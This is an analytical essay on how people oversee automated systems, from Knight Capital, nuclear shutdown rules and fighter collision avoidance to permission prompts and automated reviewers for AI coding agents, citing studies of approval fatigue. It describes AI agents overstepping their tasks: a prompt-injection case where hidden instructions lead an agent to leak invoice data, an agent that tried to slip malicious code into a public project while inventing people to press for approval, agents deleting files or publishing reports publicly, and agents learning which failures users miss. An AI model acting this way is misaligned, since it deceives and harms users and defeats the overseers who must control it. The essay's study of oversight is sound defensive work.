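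2. In July 2012 Knight installed new code on its eight servers, reusing the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work.
3. On 1 August, orders that reached this server turned on Power Peg. Without a working counter, it went on buying and selling shares after the customers' orders were complete.

The program turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

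The account where these shares collected had a limit of $2 million. If the position had grown at an even pace, it would have passed that limit within the first second. But nobody had connected the limit to the program that sent the orders, so the orders continued. Senior staff saw the position growing on a monitoring screen that gave no alarms, did not show the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails about the fault before the market opened. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them.

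Knight's staff could have disconnected the program at any time, but they looked for the fault while the program kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers run Power Peg too. The SEC criticised Knight for having no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Such guidance would have helped, since a person can disconnect a system without knowing what is wrong with it. But even disconnecting the program after one minute would have left Knight with about $150 million of unwanted trades, assuming they built up at an even pace.

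One of Knight's trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically when their losses passed a limit. Since 2011 an SEC rule had also required brokers to check orders automatically before sending them, and to block any that would exceed the firm's capital limits, had the wrong price or size, or looked like duplicates. Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate of compliance five months before the accident. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

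### A five-second pause

Unlike Knight's faulty program, the programs in the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 were following their instructions, but their interaction accelerated the selling. A fund manager's program was selling E-minis, contracts whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, it sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought the contracts at first and then sold them aggressively. Their selling increased the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. The index fell about 3% in four minutes, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*.

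At 2:45:28 p.m., the exchange's software paused trading in E-minis for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but no trade could go through (IFM, 2011). Prices then steadied and began to recover, although the fund's program kept selling until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credits the pause with giving traders time to place the orders the market lacked. This is plausible, but CME was judging its own safeguard, and buyers might have returned at those prices anyway. Five seconds is too short for most people to find out why a market is falling, so the pause probably helped mainly by interrupting the programs' reactions to each other. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that a committee advising the regulators also thought the pause had worked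 well, but warned that five seconds might be too short after major news.

The pause did not cover individual shares, and exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades as erroneous. In June 2010 the SEC approved a rule that halted trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). From 2013, exchanges replaced this rule with price bands, which block trades outside a set range and halt trading if the price stays at the edge of the range for 15 seconds.

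Automatic halts can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, the new rules triggered almost 1,300 halts, many of them in funds that hold baskets of shares, and traders struggled to price a fund when they could not trade it. Price limits also can't replace a broker's limit on its own orders, because a broker can buy a ruinous number of shares across 80 companies while moving each price by only a few per cent.

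### Thirty minutes without an operator

If the power, pressure or temperature in a nuclear reactor passes a set limit, a protection system shuts the reactor down by inserting control rods, which stop the chain reaction. In many reactors, electromagnets hold the rods above the core, so the rods also drop if the electricity fails. The fuel still gives off heat after a shutdown, so safety systems have to keep cooling it.

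*Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at ONR, the UK's nuclear regulator, states that safety systems should start automatically if a fault needs a response in less than about 30 minutes, and that nobody should need to intervene for about 30 minutes. The association of Western European nuclear regulators uses the same figure for reactors but counts from the start of the event, while ONR counts from the moment the control room shows that a safety system is needed.

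Suppose a pump fails and operators have to open a valve within 45 minutes of the alarm. Analysts estimate that the operators will understand the fault after 12 minutes and take 10 minutes to open the valve. In the plant's safety analysis, the analysts must still assume that the operators start no earlier than minute 30, so they finish at minute 40, with five minutes to spare. If the operators need 38 minutes to understand the fault, they finish at minute 48, which is too late. The designers then have to change the plant, for example by adding a larger water tank that cools the fuel for longer.

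ONR calls the 30 minutes a design principle, and the figure does not come from measuring operators. It is based on the premise that people are most likely to make mistakes just after something goes wrong, when they face many alarms and do not yet understand the situation. ONR accepts shorter times for simple tasks outside the control room, such as a crane driver stopping the crane when an alarm sounds.

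The United States considered a time rule of its own but did not adopt one. *Item B-17*, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes a 1982 analysis that assumed automatic controls fail about once in 10,000 uses, and trained operators about once in 100 when highly stressed and once in 1,000 later on. The NRC closed the question in 2000 without new requirements because plants had improved their training, simulators and emergency procedures. According to the NRC, its advisers had earlier opposed relying on an industry standard for response times because they could not review its technical basis. The evidence for any particular number of minutes is therefore weak, though overestimating the time operators need does less harm than underestimating it.

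Under ONR's principles, operators can use the 30 minutes to start a safety system early or step in if it fails, but they cannot switch it off while it is responding correctly to a danger signal. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania shows why. Emergency pumps started automatically, but a misleading instrument reading made the operators think there was too much water in the cooling system. They cut back the flow, and part of the core melted.

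This arrangement guarantees the machine control. The same guarantee would have been disastrous for MCAS on the 737 MAX, but it is safer in a reactor because protection systems compare several independent sensors and a needless shutdown is usually expensive rather than deadly.

### The fighter that pulls itself up

A fighter pilot in a tight turn can lose consciousness as blood drains from the brain. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes a student who blacked out in an F-16 while turning at more than eight times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet. It was less than four seconds from hitting the ground, then rolled upright, climbed and levelled off by itself.

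The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, had taken control of the aircraft. It predicts the aircraft's path and compares the path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot does nothing, the system levels the wings, pulls up hard and returns control to the pilot.

Earlier systems only gave warnings. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, explain that these systems were prone to false alarms and could not help a pilot who was unconscious or disoriented. But pilots can turn off a system that takes control, so its designers had to win them over. The designers therefore ranked avoiding the ground third, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way. The FAA VAIL Project notes that the system does nothing if it cannot confirm that the danger is real.

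The designers also had to decide how late the system should act. Test pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up at the last moment they found comfortable. This gave the designers a "nuisance budget", the time between that moment and the last moment the aircraft could still clear the ground. If the budget is 1.5 seconds, for example, a system that waits until those 1.5 seconds have begun won't annoy an alert pilot, who would already have pulled up.

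Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots, who trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. They also valued its reliability, its familiar manoeuvre, and two arrows on the display that move towards each other as it gets closer to acting. Shapiro reports that it had made 1,670 automatic recoveries in tests without a failure. Test pilots know a system unusually well, so pilots in ordinary squadrons may have needed more persuading. Some might also trust it too much, and Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots could fly more aggressively if they expect it to save them.

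Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. Israel is now buying it for its own F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The count of saves calls for some caution, because Lockheed Martin helped develop the system and someone has to judge in each case that the pilot would not have recovered in time. A comparison of crash rates before and after would be stronger evidence. Still, there is little doubt that the system saved the pilot in cases like the unconscious student's.

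Defence Blog reports that pilots can override the system, so they kept the final authority that many of them had insisted on. They should rarely need the override while they are alert, and they can't use it if they lose consciousness.

### The Patriot shootings

Patriot, a US Army air defence system, also has to act within seconds or minutes, but a mistake can kill the people it is meant to protect. Its software classifies the objects its radar detects. In semi-automatic mode, a person decides whether to launch a missile at an object. In automatic mode, the system launches one unless a person stops it.

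On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men on board. The battery's software had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars, and the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The British Ministry of Defence reported in 2004 that the aircraft's identification signal had probably failed.

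The crew had little to base a different decision on. Their communications equipment had not arrived, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace that other units had. The software's criteria for this kind of missile covered weapons from around the world, not just those Iraq might have. The Army had also trained crews to react quickly and trust the system. The ministry found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

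On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes the incident in his 2018 book *Army of None*. A ballistic missile that did not exist appeared on the operators' screens, and an officer ordered the launchers from standby to ready in case the battery needed them. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired. This was a mode error, much like those airline pilots make.

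In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, criticised the heavy reliance on automatic operation and called for more operator control. But the crew that shot down the Tornado had itself decided to launch, so requiring its consent would not have saved the aircraft. A crew needs evidence that does not come from the software it is checking. Giving people a veto can also add to the pressure on them. In *Effects of Automation Level and Task Demands on Workload, Performance, and Trust*, Watkins, Grasso and colleagues found that people in a simulated nuclear control room sometimes felt more rushed and more heavily loaded under management by exception, where the automation acts unless they veto it, than under management by consent, where it needs their approval.

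Even a very accurate classifier would have made some mistakes. The board counted 41,000 coalition flights and 60 Patriot deployments, which allows for up to 2.46 million encounters. If the software misidentified one friendly aircraft per million encounters, it would have made two or three mistakes. Most flights never came near most batteries, so the true error rate was probably higher. But holding fire was dangerous too, since the board judged that Patriot had destroyed at least eight of the nine Iraqi ballistic missiles it engaged.

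### Setting limits before the event

| Field | What people decide in advance | What happens automatically | What people do during the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | Limits on orders, capital and price swings | Brokers' systems block orders and exchanges halt trading | Disconnect faulty systems and find the cause |
| Nuclear plants | Danger limits, and enough cooling for about 30 minutes | The reactor shuts down and cooling starts | Diagnose the fault, and start any safety system that has failed |
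| Fighter aircraft | How late to pull up, and how | The aircraft climbs away from the ground | Fly, and override the system if necessary |
| Patriot in 2003 | What counts as a threat, and which mode to use | The software classifies targets and, in automatic mode, launches | Approve or stop a launch, often with little time |

The safer arrangements divide authority according to the time available, as Inagaki's analysis of take-offs does. They also set limits that take effect before harm occurs, without anyone having to notice a problem. In the Knight and Patriot cases, people had to catch mistakes that the machine was making faster than they could diagnose them.

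A safe fallback action helps a great deal. Rejecting an order, shutting down a reactor or climbing for a few seconds usually does little harm, even when unnecessary. Patriot had no such action, because both launching and holding fire could kill people. Clearer rules and better information could still reduce the errors.

AI agents are harder to limit in this way, because their tasks vary and the signs of danger are often difficult to measure. Height above the ground means much the same on every flight, but the number of files an agent deletes means little unless we know what they contain. Claude Code was deleting about 540 files a second in total, so a limit of 100 deletions would have stopped it in about a fifth of a second. But that limit would have blocked the work the developer wanted, which involved deleting about 7,300 files. A limit on volume would also not stop an agent from emailing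 one confidential document to the wrong person.

Testing also covers less of what an agent might do. Auto GCAS has one manoeuvre, and its designers tested it 1,670 times. An agent can combine its tools in ways that nobody has tested. If one command is blocked, an agent may find another with the same effect, whereas Knight's program could not have looked for a way around a $2 million limit.

Some of an agent's actions, however, resemble trading. If an agent buys office supplies, the bank can refuse any payment that would take the month's total above $500. The agent may still order the wrong paper, but the limit caps the loss without anyone having to watch, provided the agent cannot change the limit or use another card.

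## Does it work to have a person approve each action of an AI agent?

Most of an agent's actions are harder to limit than its spending, so designers often have the agent ask its user for permission. Each permission prompt is a request to approve a single action, so it is management by consent applied one step at a time.

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code shows a typical prompt. The agent wants to run a project's tests, so it stops and displays a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself (npm test) and a question asking whether to proceed. The user can choose:

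- yes
- yes, and don't ask again about commands that begin this way
- yes, and let an automated check review actions from now on (some prompts leave this out)
- no.

In this manual mode, Claude Code asks before it edits a file or runs most commands, but generally not before it reads or searches the project's files. If the user answers no without giving a reason, the agent stops, but if they give one, it tries something else. The "don't ask again" option can save a rule that also applies to later sessions on the same project, so one keypress may approve hundreds of later actions.

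The program around the model enforces these rules, so the agent cannot lose them the way Summer Yue's email agent lost her instruction to ask first. The user can stop the action, but they also have to recognise when they should.

### What the user can tell from a prompt

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most prompts in commercial agents show a raw command on a single line, which gives the user very little information. The command "npm test", for instance, runs whatever the project's files define as its tests. If the agent has changed that definition, the user sees the same words but approves something different. Prompts for editing files are more informative because they often show the lines that will change.

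*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A few reports involved both problems. The reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they can't show how often a prompt prevented damage.

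An action can also be harmful only because of what the agent did earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, so the user has no reason to refuse.

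They tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Everyone judged 12 requests, half of them harmful.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of the agent's steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
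| The same facts, with their combined effect summed up in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from summarizing it could be due to chance, as could the small rise in refusals of harmless requests.

Better prompts also take longer to read. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and one is harmful. At the rates in the table, replacing the short description with the fullest prompt would raise the user's chance of catching it from 45% to 76%. But the user would spend about nine hours on the prompts instead of four and a half, and would refuse about 142 harmless requests instead of 83. Few people would keep that up, so a prompt that works well for 12 requests may not work for 1,000.

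### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a much larger study, with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation was about. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The research company running the sessions recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

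The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check, which uses an AI model to review actions, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the people and the check would have caught 943 commands, or 89.6%, which is only 0.6 percentage points more than the check alone. The people caught six of the 116 commands that the check missed, or about 5%. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, so they tended to miss the same commands that the check did.

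Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue does not explain why testers missed about five in six dangerous commands early on. The drop may also overstate the effect of fatigue, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. The early and late rates therefore come from different people, and testers who clicked through prompts quickly may have been more likely to reach 50.

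The testers also had little to lose, because they were not working on their own code. People whose own files were at risk would probably have been more careful, though we don't know by how much. But the testers may have been more careful than usual because they knew they were being evaluated.

Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, used the study to support making the automated check the default for new sessions on most of its plans. The study compared the check with people who mostly were not reading closely. Anthropic had conceded in an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, that the check was "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves every action. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison was convinced that the check is better than constantly asking people, but pointed out that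 it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands (Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*).

Anthropic also gives no figure for how many harmless commands the testers or the check blocked in the study. A reviewer who refused everything would have caught all 1,053 dangerous commands, but the agent would have been useless. In the earlier post, Anthropic reported that the check had blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in its employees' real work. The check therefore probably didn't reach 89% by blocking almost everything, though the 0.4% figure comes from an earlier version tested on different commands.

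These weaknesses make the size of the gap uncertain but are unlikely to reverse the result. Even if people protecting their own code were three times as vigilant, they would catch only about 41% of such commands.

People did better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Participants from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones.

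Hossain and colleagues' volunteers also caught 45% of harmful requests with the least informative prompt. In both experiments, each person made fewer than 20 decisions and should have refused at least a third of the requests. Anthropic's testers might see dozens of harmless prompts before a single dangerous one, which is closer to how people use a coding agent. The higher rates show how well people can catch harmful requests when they have few to judge and good reason to be suspicious.

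### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic sees this as a sign that many people click by reflex, but the figure is weak evidence of that because most requests are harmless.

An approval rate doesn't show whether a reviewer catches dangerous requests. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous. A perfect reviewer would approve the other 999, or 99.9%. A reviewer who approves 97% refuses 30, which might be the dangerous one and 29 others they didn't want. But if they refused 30 at random, the dangerous one would get through 97% of the time. To tell these two reviewers apart, we need to know which requests they refused, so a study with planted commands is more useful than an approval rate.

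Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they are willing to refuse. The comparison with individual actions suggests that people examine plans more closely, but it doesn't prove this. A plan probably gives them more to disagree with than a command to run the tests, and rejecting it may just be a way of asking for changes.

Users' settings are more revealing. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts turned off. About half of active users have written rules that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules are broad enough to allow almost anything. However these users handle the remaining prompts, they have stopped reviewing many actions.

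People who repeatedly approve an agent's actions do not necessarily trust it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that they may be acting out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. An agent that learns from such approvals to ask less often could be learning from its user's tiredness. Users may not be able to correct this, either. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a preliminary study of 12 people, found that participants could describe paying less attention to an agent's work but might not notice it at the time.

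*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often, but also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to have moved from approving each action towards watching and stepping in, which may suit them better. But this brings back the risk that an action will be over before they can stop it.

### When more review lets more danger through

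If reviewers get tired, sending them more requests could make an agent less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a system that lets low-risk actions run and sends the others to a person. The person catches every dangerous action until they have reviewed a certain number of requests, called their capacity. After that:

reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (reviews beyond capacity), but never less than 0.2

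A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action among the first 25 requests. The chance of catching one is 50% at the 50th request and 20% from the 65th onwards.

For example, suppose an agent takes 100 actions, ten of them dangerous and spread evenly through the session. Software ranks the actions by risk, but imperfectly. Its 20 riskiest include six of the dangerous actions, and its 40 riskiest include nine. With a capacity of 25, the average results are:

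| Actions sent to the reviewer | Dangerous actions nobody reviews | Dangerous actions the reviewer misses | Total that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 40 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

Sending all 100 actions to the reviewer is the worst choice, because harmless requests use up the attention that the dangerous ones need. The extra requests would do no harm if the reviewer could see the riskiest actions first, but an agent usually has to ask for approval as it works, so the requests can't be sorted by risk beforehand.

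Turan's own simulation has the same pattern. With a reviewer capacity of 25, the best policy sends 64% of actions to the reviewer and lets 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when every action is sent. An attacker could exploit this by hiding a malicious action among harmless ones. If the system sends 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions give the attack a 40% chance of success. If it sends only 26%, the attacker needs more than 100 before the reviewer starts to miss anything.

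Only part of this has been measured. An AI model scored the risk of 125 realistic commands and other agent actions, which Turan had labelled by hand and deliberately made difficult. About two-thirds counted as dangerous, far more than in ordinary work. To catch every dangerous action in this set, the system had to send almost everything to a person. Turan also measured how far three AI models, acting as reviewers with different roles, agreed on what was risky. They scored 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

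Turan assumed the capacity, the rate of decline and the 20% minimum, and acknowledges that the result follows from assuming that reviewers tire. The model therefore shows that extra review can backfire, but not how many requests it takes. In Yan's experiment, there was no sign that reducing an already low number of prompts helped. For one group, an automated reviewer cut the prompts from 18 to 10 while still showing people all seven unrequested actions. That group blocked 53.9% of those actions, compared with 59.6% for people who saw all 18 prompts. This doesn't contradict the model, since 18 requests may be within most people's capacity.

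Anthropic's results cast more doubt on the assumption that a fresh reviewer catches every dangerous action. Suppose instead that the reviewer in the example catches 17% of dangerous actions in the first 50 requests and 5% after that. The numbers of dangerous actions that get through become 9.0, 8.5 and 8.9. Sending 40 is still best, but the choice makes little difference. Asking less often won't achieve much if people also miss most dangerous actions when they are fresh.

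### Agents that weaken their overseers

In Turan's model, only the number of requests wears the reviewer down. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the design of agents also weakens the people who oversee them.

They argue that the user wants the agent to finish the task but also has to check what it does, and every careful check delays the work. Checking means following the agent's reasoning, plans, choice of tools and exchanges with other software, which appear faster than anyone can read them. Developers usually display this material in whatever form the agent produces it, without working out what a person needs to know to decide. The agent also chooses when to call on the user, who may be doing something else.

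People cope by taking shortcuts, such as assuming the agent will follow its plan. Mitchell and colleagues think training on careless approvals could favour agents that write confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, even if no developer intends this. An agent might also learn which failures its user is unlikely to notice.

The earlier steps fit research on automation and on developers who use coding agents. The effect of training is a prediction, which Mitchell and colleagues call a potential feedback loop. They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, and reply that a search engine gives people results to judge, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in the middle of a plan. The difference is real, but experienced users interrupt agents more often, which suggests that some people do adapt.

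Mitchell and colleagues recommend choosing reviewers who do not benefit from the work being approved. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether the reviewer catches them. Anthropic did something similar once, for research, but an employer could do it regularly and give reviewers a break or a different task when they start missing the errors. This would measure a reviewer's vigilance far better than an approval rate. It is also a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and managers might use the results to judge people's performance.

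### What people still catch

An outsider of this kind stopped an AI agent in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI models could carry out cyberattacks, with internet access on and some safeguards off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how one agent went beyond its task and tried to get malicious code into a real public software project, inventing people to press for its approval. A human maintainer of the project refused the code.

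This is good evidence that human review can stop a serious attack, even when an agent is trying to deceive the reviewer. But the maintainer's job was very different from answering permission prompts. They were judging a stranger's proposed change to their own project, and they didn't need the agent to finish its task. AISI also warns that the margin was sometimes narrow and depended on people's vigilance, and that no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent. The case supports having someone examine an important change before it takes effect, but it doesn't show that people should approve every command leading up to it.

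People also catch some bad actions when asked to approve them. To test its automated check, Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. Some came from sessions where an employee had refused the action. If people stopped reviewing actions altogether, developers would lose a source of examples showing where their checks fail.

Users also know what they want, which an automated check has to infer. In Yan's experiment, 79% of the people who approved every action refused to let the assistant post publicly that the user was travelling, but only 12% refused to let it phone the airport to confirm a flight. Yan counted both as overreach because the user had asked for neither. Excluding the phone call raises the share of unrequested actions these people blocked from 60% to 68%. More worryingly, about a third let the assistant read private messages or permanently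 delete an old timesheet. But approving an unrequested action isn't always a mistake. The assistant also offered to buy a $25 airport lounge pass, which a real user might well have wanted.

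## What can take the place of approving each action?

People who review dozens of harmless commands tend to miss a dangerous one. They may do better if the agent asks them to approve something larger than a single command, or asks less often. A user can approve a plan, set limits before the work starts, have an automated reviewer judge individual actions, watch the agent and interrupt it, or check the work afterwards. Each arrangement divides authority differently, and careful users combine several.

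### Approving a plan

In its planning mode, Claude Code studies a project without changing it, writes a plan, and waits for the user to accept it. The user then gives the agent all the access the plan needs. If plan approval replaces permission prompts, the agent may not ask again until it has finished. The user can still interrupt, but first has to notice a reason to.

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and only 3% of single actions, but approval rates don't measure how often people catch something dangerous. Plans also don't necessarily account for most rejections. If a task has one plan and 60 commands that need approval, then at these rates the user rejects an average of 0.39 plans and 1.8 commands. A better test of whether people catch danger would be to hide a harmful step in a plan and count how many notice it, as Anthropic did with single commands.

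There is still a good argument for plans, because a misunderstanding about the goal is easiest to correct before the work begins, and the user is the best judge of the goal.

A plan offers less protection once something goes wrong. Anthropic describes a case among its own staff in which an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. A user who had approved "upload the report" would have had no reason to expect that. The plan could state what the agent will do if a step fails, but nobody can foresee every failure. A plan is also written in ordinary prose, so software can't check a command against it as easily as against a list of permitted folders.

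### Limits set in advance

A sandbox is an isolated environment where an agent can run commands but has no access to anything outside. The user keeps control of what lies outside without having to notice a harmful command, and the agent can work at full speed inside. If the developer who lost 48,218 files had run Claude Code from an account that could not change the live files, the deletion would have failed at the first one, because the operating system checks permission for the real file regardless of which folder or junction led to it.

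Sandboxes take work to maintain. Anthropic points out that someone has to configure each new capability, and that tasks needing the network or the host computer break the isolation. An agent repairing a payment page, for example, has to contact a payment company. One compromise is to give the agent narrow permissions, such as letting it read one database without changing it, or contact the payment company's test service but not the real one.

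In *Agent-Native Applications*, Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) extend this to software built from several agents. The developer writes a specification that lists the agents, their tools and data, what each may do, and the points where a person must answer. One program checks the agents' interactions against the specification and another controls whether the agents can change the arrangement itself, so nothing relies on the agents restraining themselves. A prototype demonstrates some of these mechanisms, but not whether developers would write good specifications.

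Some companies name actions that an agent may never take automatically. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for Anthropic about satisfied customers, gives two examples. Engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, block commands that delete a folder and its contents. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set Claude Code not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people. These rules are easy to state and don't require an estimate of how likely the agent is to be wrong.

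Limits on what an agent can do fail when people loosen them. A seemingly narrow rule, such as one allowing any command that begins with "python", can let the agent delete files or send data anywhere, because a Python program can do both. Many Claude Code users have written such rules, and in June 2026 the share of users with rules of their own was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, according to Anthropic. Each rule immediately saves the user some prompts, while the harm it allows may never happen. A company can guard against this by putting someone other than the hurried user in charge of the limits. The agent must not be able to edit them either.

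### An automated reviewer

Fixed limits can't settle cases that depend on what the user meant. Claude Code's auto mode leaves these to a second AI model, the automated check that Anthropic compared with 1,053 human testers. Anthropic describes the process, which in outline runs as follows:

1. When the user turns auto mode on, Claude Code sets aside any permission rule broad enough to let the agent run whatever it likes.
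2. When the agent reads a web page, a file or the output of a command, a scanner looks for planted instructions. If it finds any, it adds a warning to what the agent sees.
3. Some actions go ahead without review. These include searching the project, anything that a narrow rule permits, and edits to files inside the project, which the user can check later.
4. Other actions, such as most commands, go to the reviewing model. It gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt.
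5. If the quick answer is to block, the model considers the case again, this time with reasoning. It checks the action against more than 20 rules and a few exceptions, and then asks whether the user authorised it.
6. If the model still objects, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer method, without trying to get round the block.
7. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If it is running without a user to ask, it stops.

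In auto mode, the reviewer can veto the agent's actions, and the user no longer approves each one but can still interrupt. The reviewer is designed never to approve a few actions, such as sending secrets outside the company. A user who wants one of these done has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves, so the veto slows the user down without removing their authority.

The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or anything the agent has read, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. But if the agent cancels job "abc123", the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up that name or invented it. The reviewer might also have been unable to determine where the junctions in the developer's old test copy led.

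The second look in step 5 makes auto mode usable. In Anthropic's tests, the quick check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the full process blocked 0.4%. But the second look also raised the share of overreaching actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% figure comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Someone who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The user could easily have said whether they had consented.

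Returning to manual approval after three blocks in a row makes sense, even though people are poor at judging long runs of prompts. If the reviewer blocked 0.4% of harmless actions at random, it would block three in a row about once in 16 million tries. Three blocks in a row probably mean that the agent keeps pursuing a goal that the reviewer does not allow, which is an authority conflict. A user who knows this has a good reason to read the next prompt carefully.

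Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged for review. An AI model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, on the level of deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

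Users chose their own mode, so this was not a randomised test. Vorwerck quotes an engineer at Gusto, a business software company, who switches out of auto mode when changing live systems, as Anthropic advises when the stakes are high. If many people do the same, serious harm will be more common in manual sessions simply because they offer more opportunities for it. But auto mode sessions may run longer, which would give the agent more time to do damage.

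The flagging could also create a difference where none exists. Suppose there are 1,000 sessions in each mode, and six in each contain serious harm. If the safety software flags 95 manual sessions, including those six, the rate of serious harm among flagged sessions is 6.3%. If it flags 250 auto mode sessions, including the six harmful ones, the rate is 2.4%. These invented numbers reproduce Anthropic's result even though the modes are equally safe. To rule this out, Anthropic would have to assign modes at random and count the harm in all sessions, including those the software did not flag.

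Somebody also has to check the reviewer. Users complain when it blocks something harmless but don't notice when it approves something harmful unless the damage shows, so their complaints push the company to make it more lenient. Gusto's staff found that about 10% of their sessions included a block and took this as evidence that the reviewer was useful, but that figure doesn't measure what the reviewer let through. A company could find out by planting dangerous commands to see whether the reviewer blocks them, and by having a person read a random sample of the actions it approved. Preferably, that person would not work for the maker of both the agent and the reviewer, since the two models may miss the same dangers.

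### Interrupting and being asked

As they gain experience, Claude Code users tend to approve fewer single actions and interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, measured both changes. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted.)

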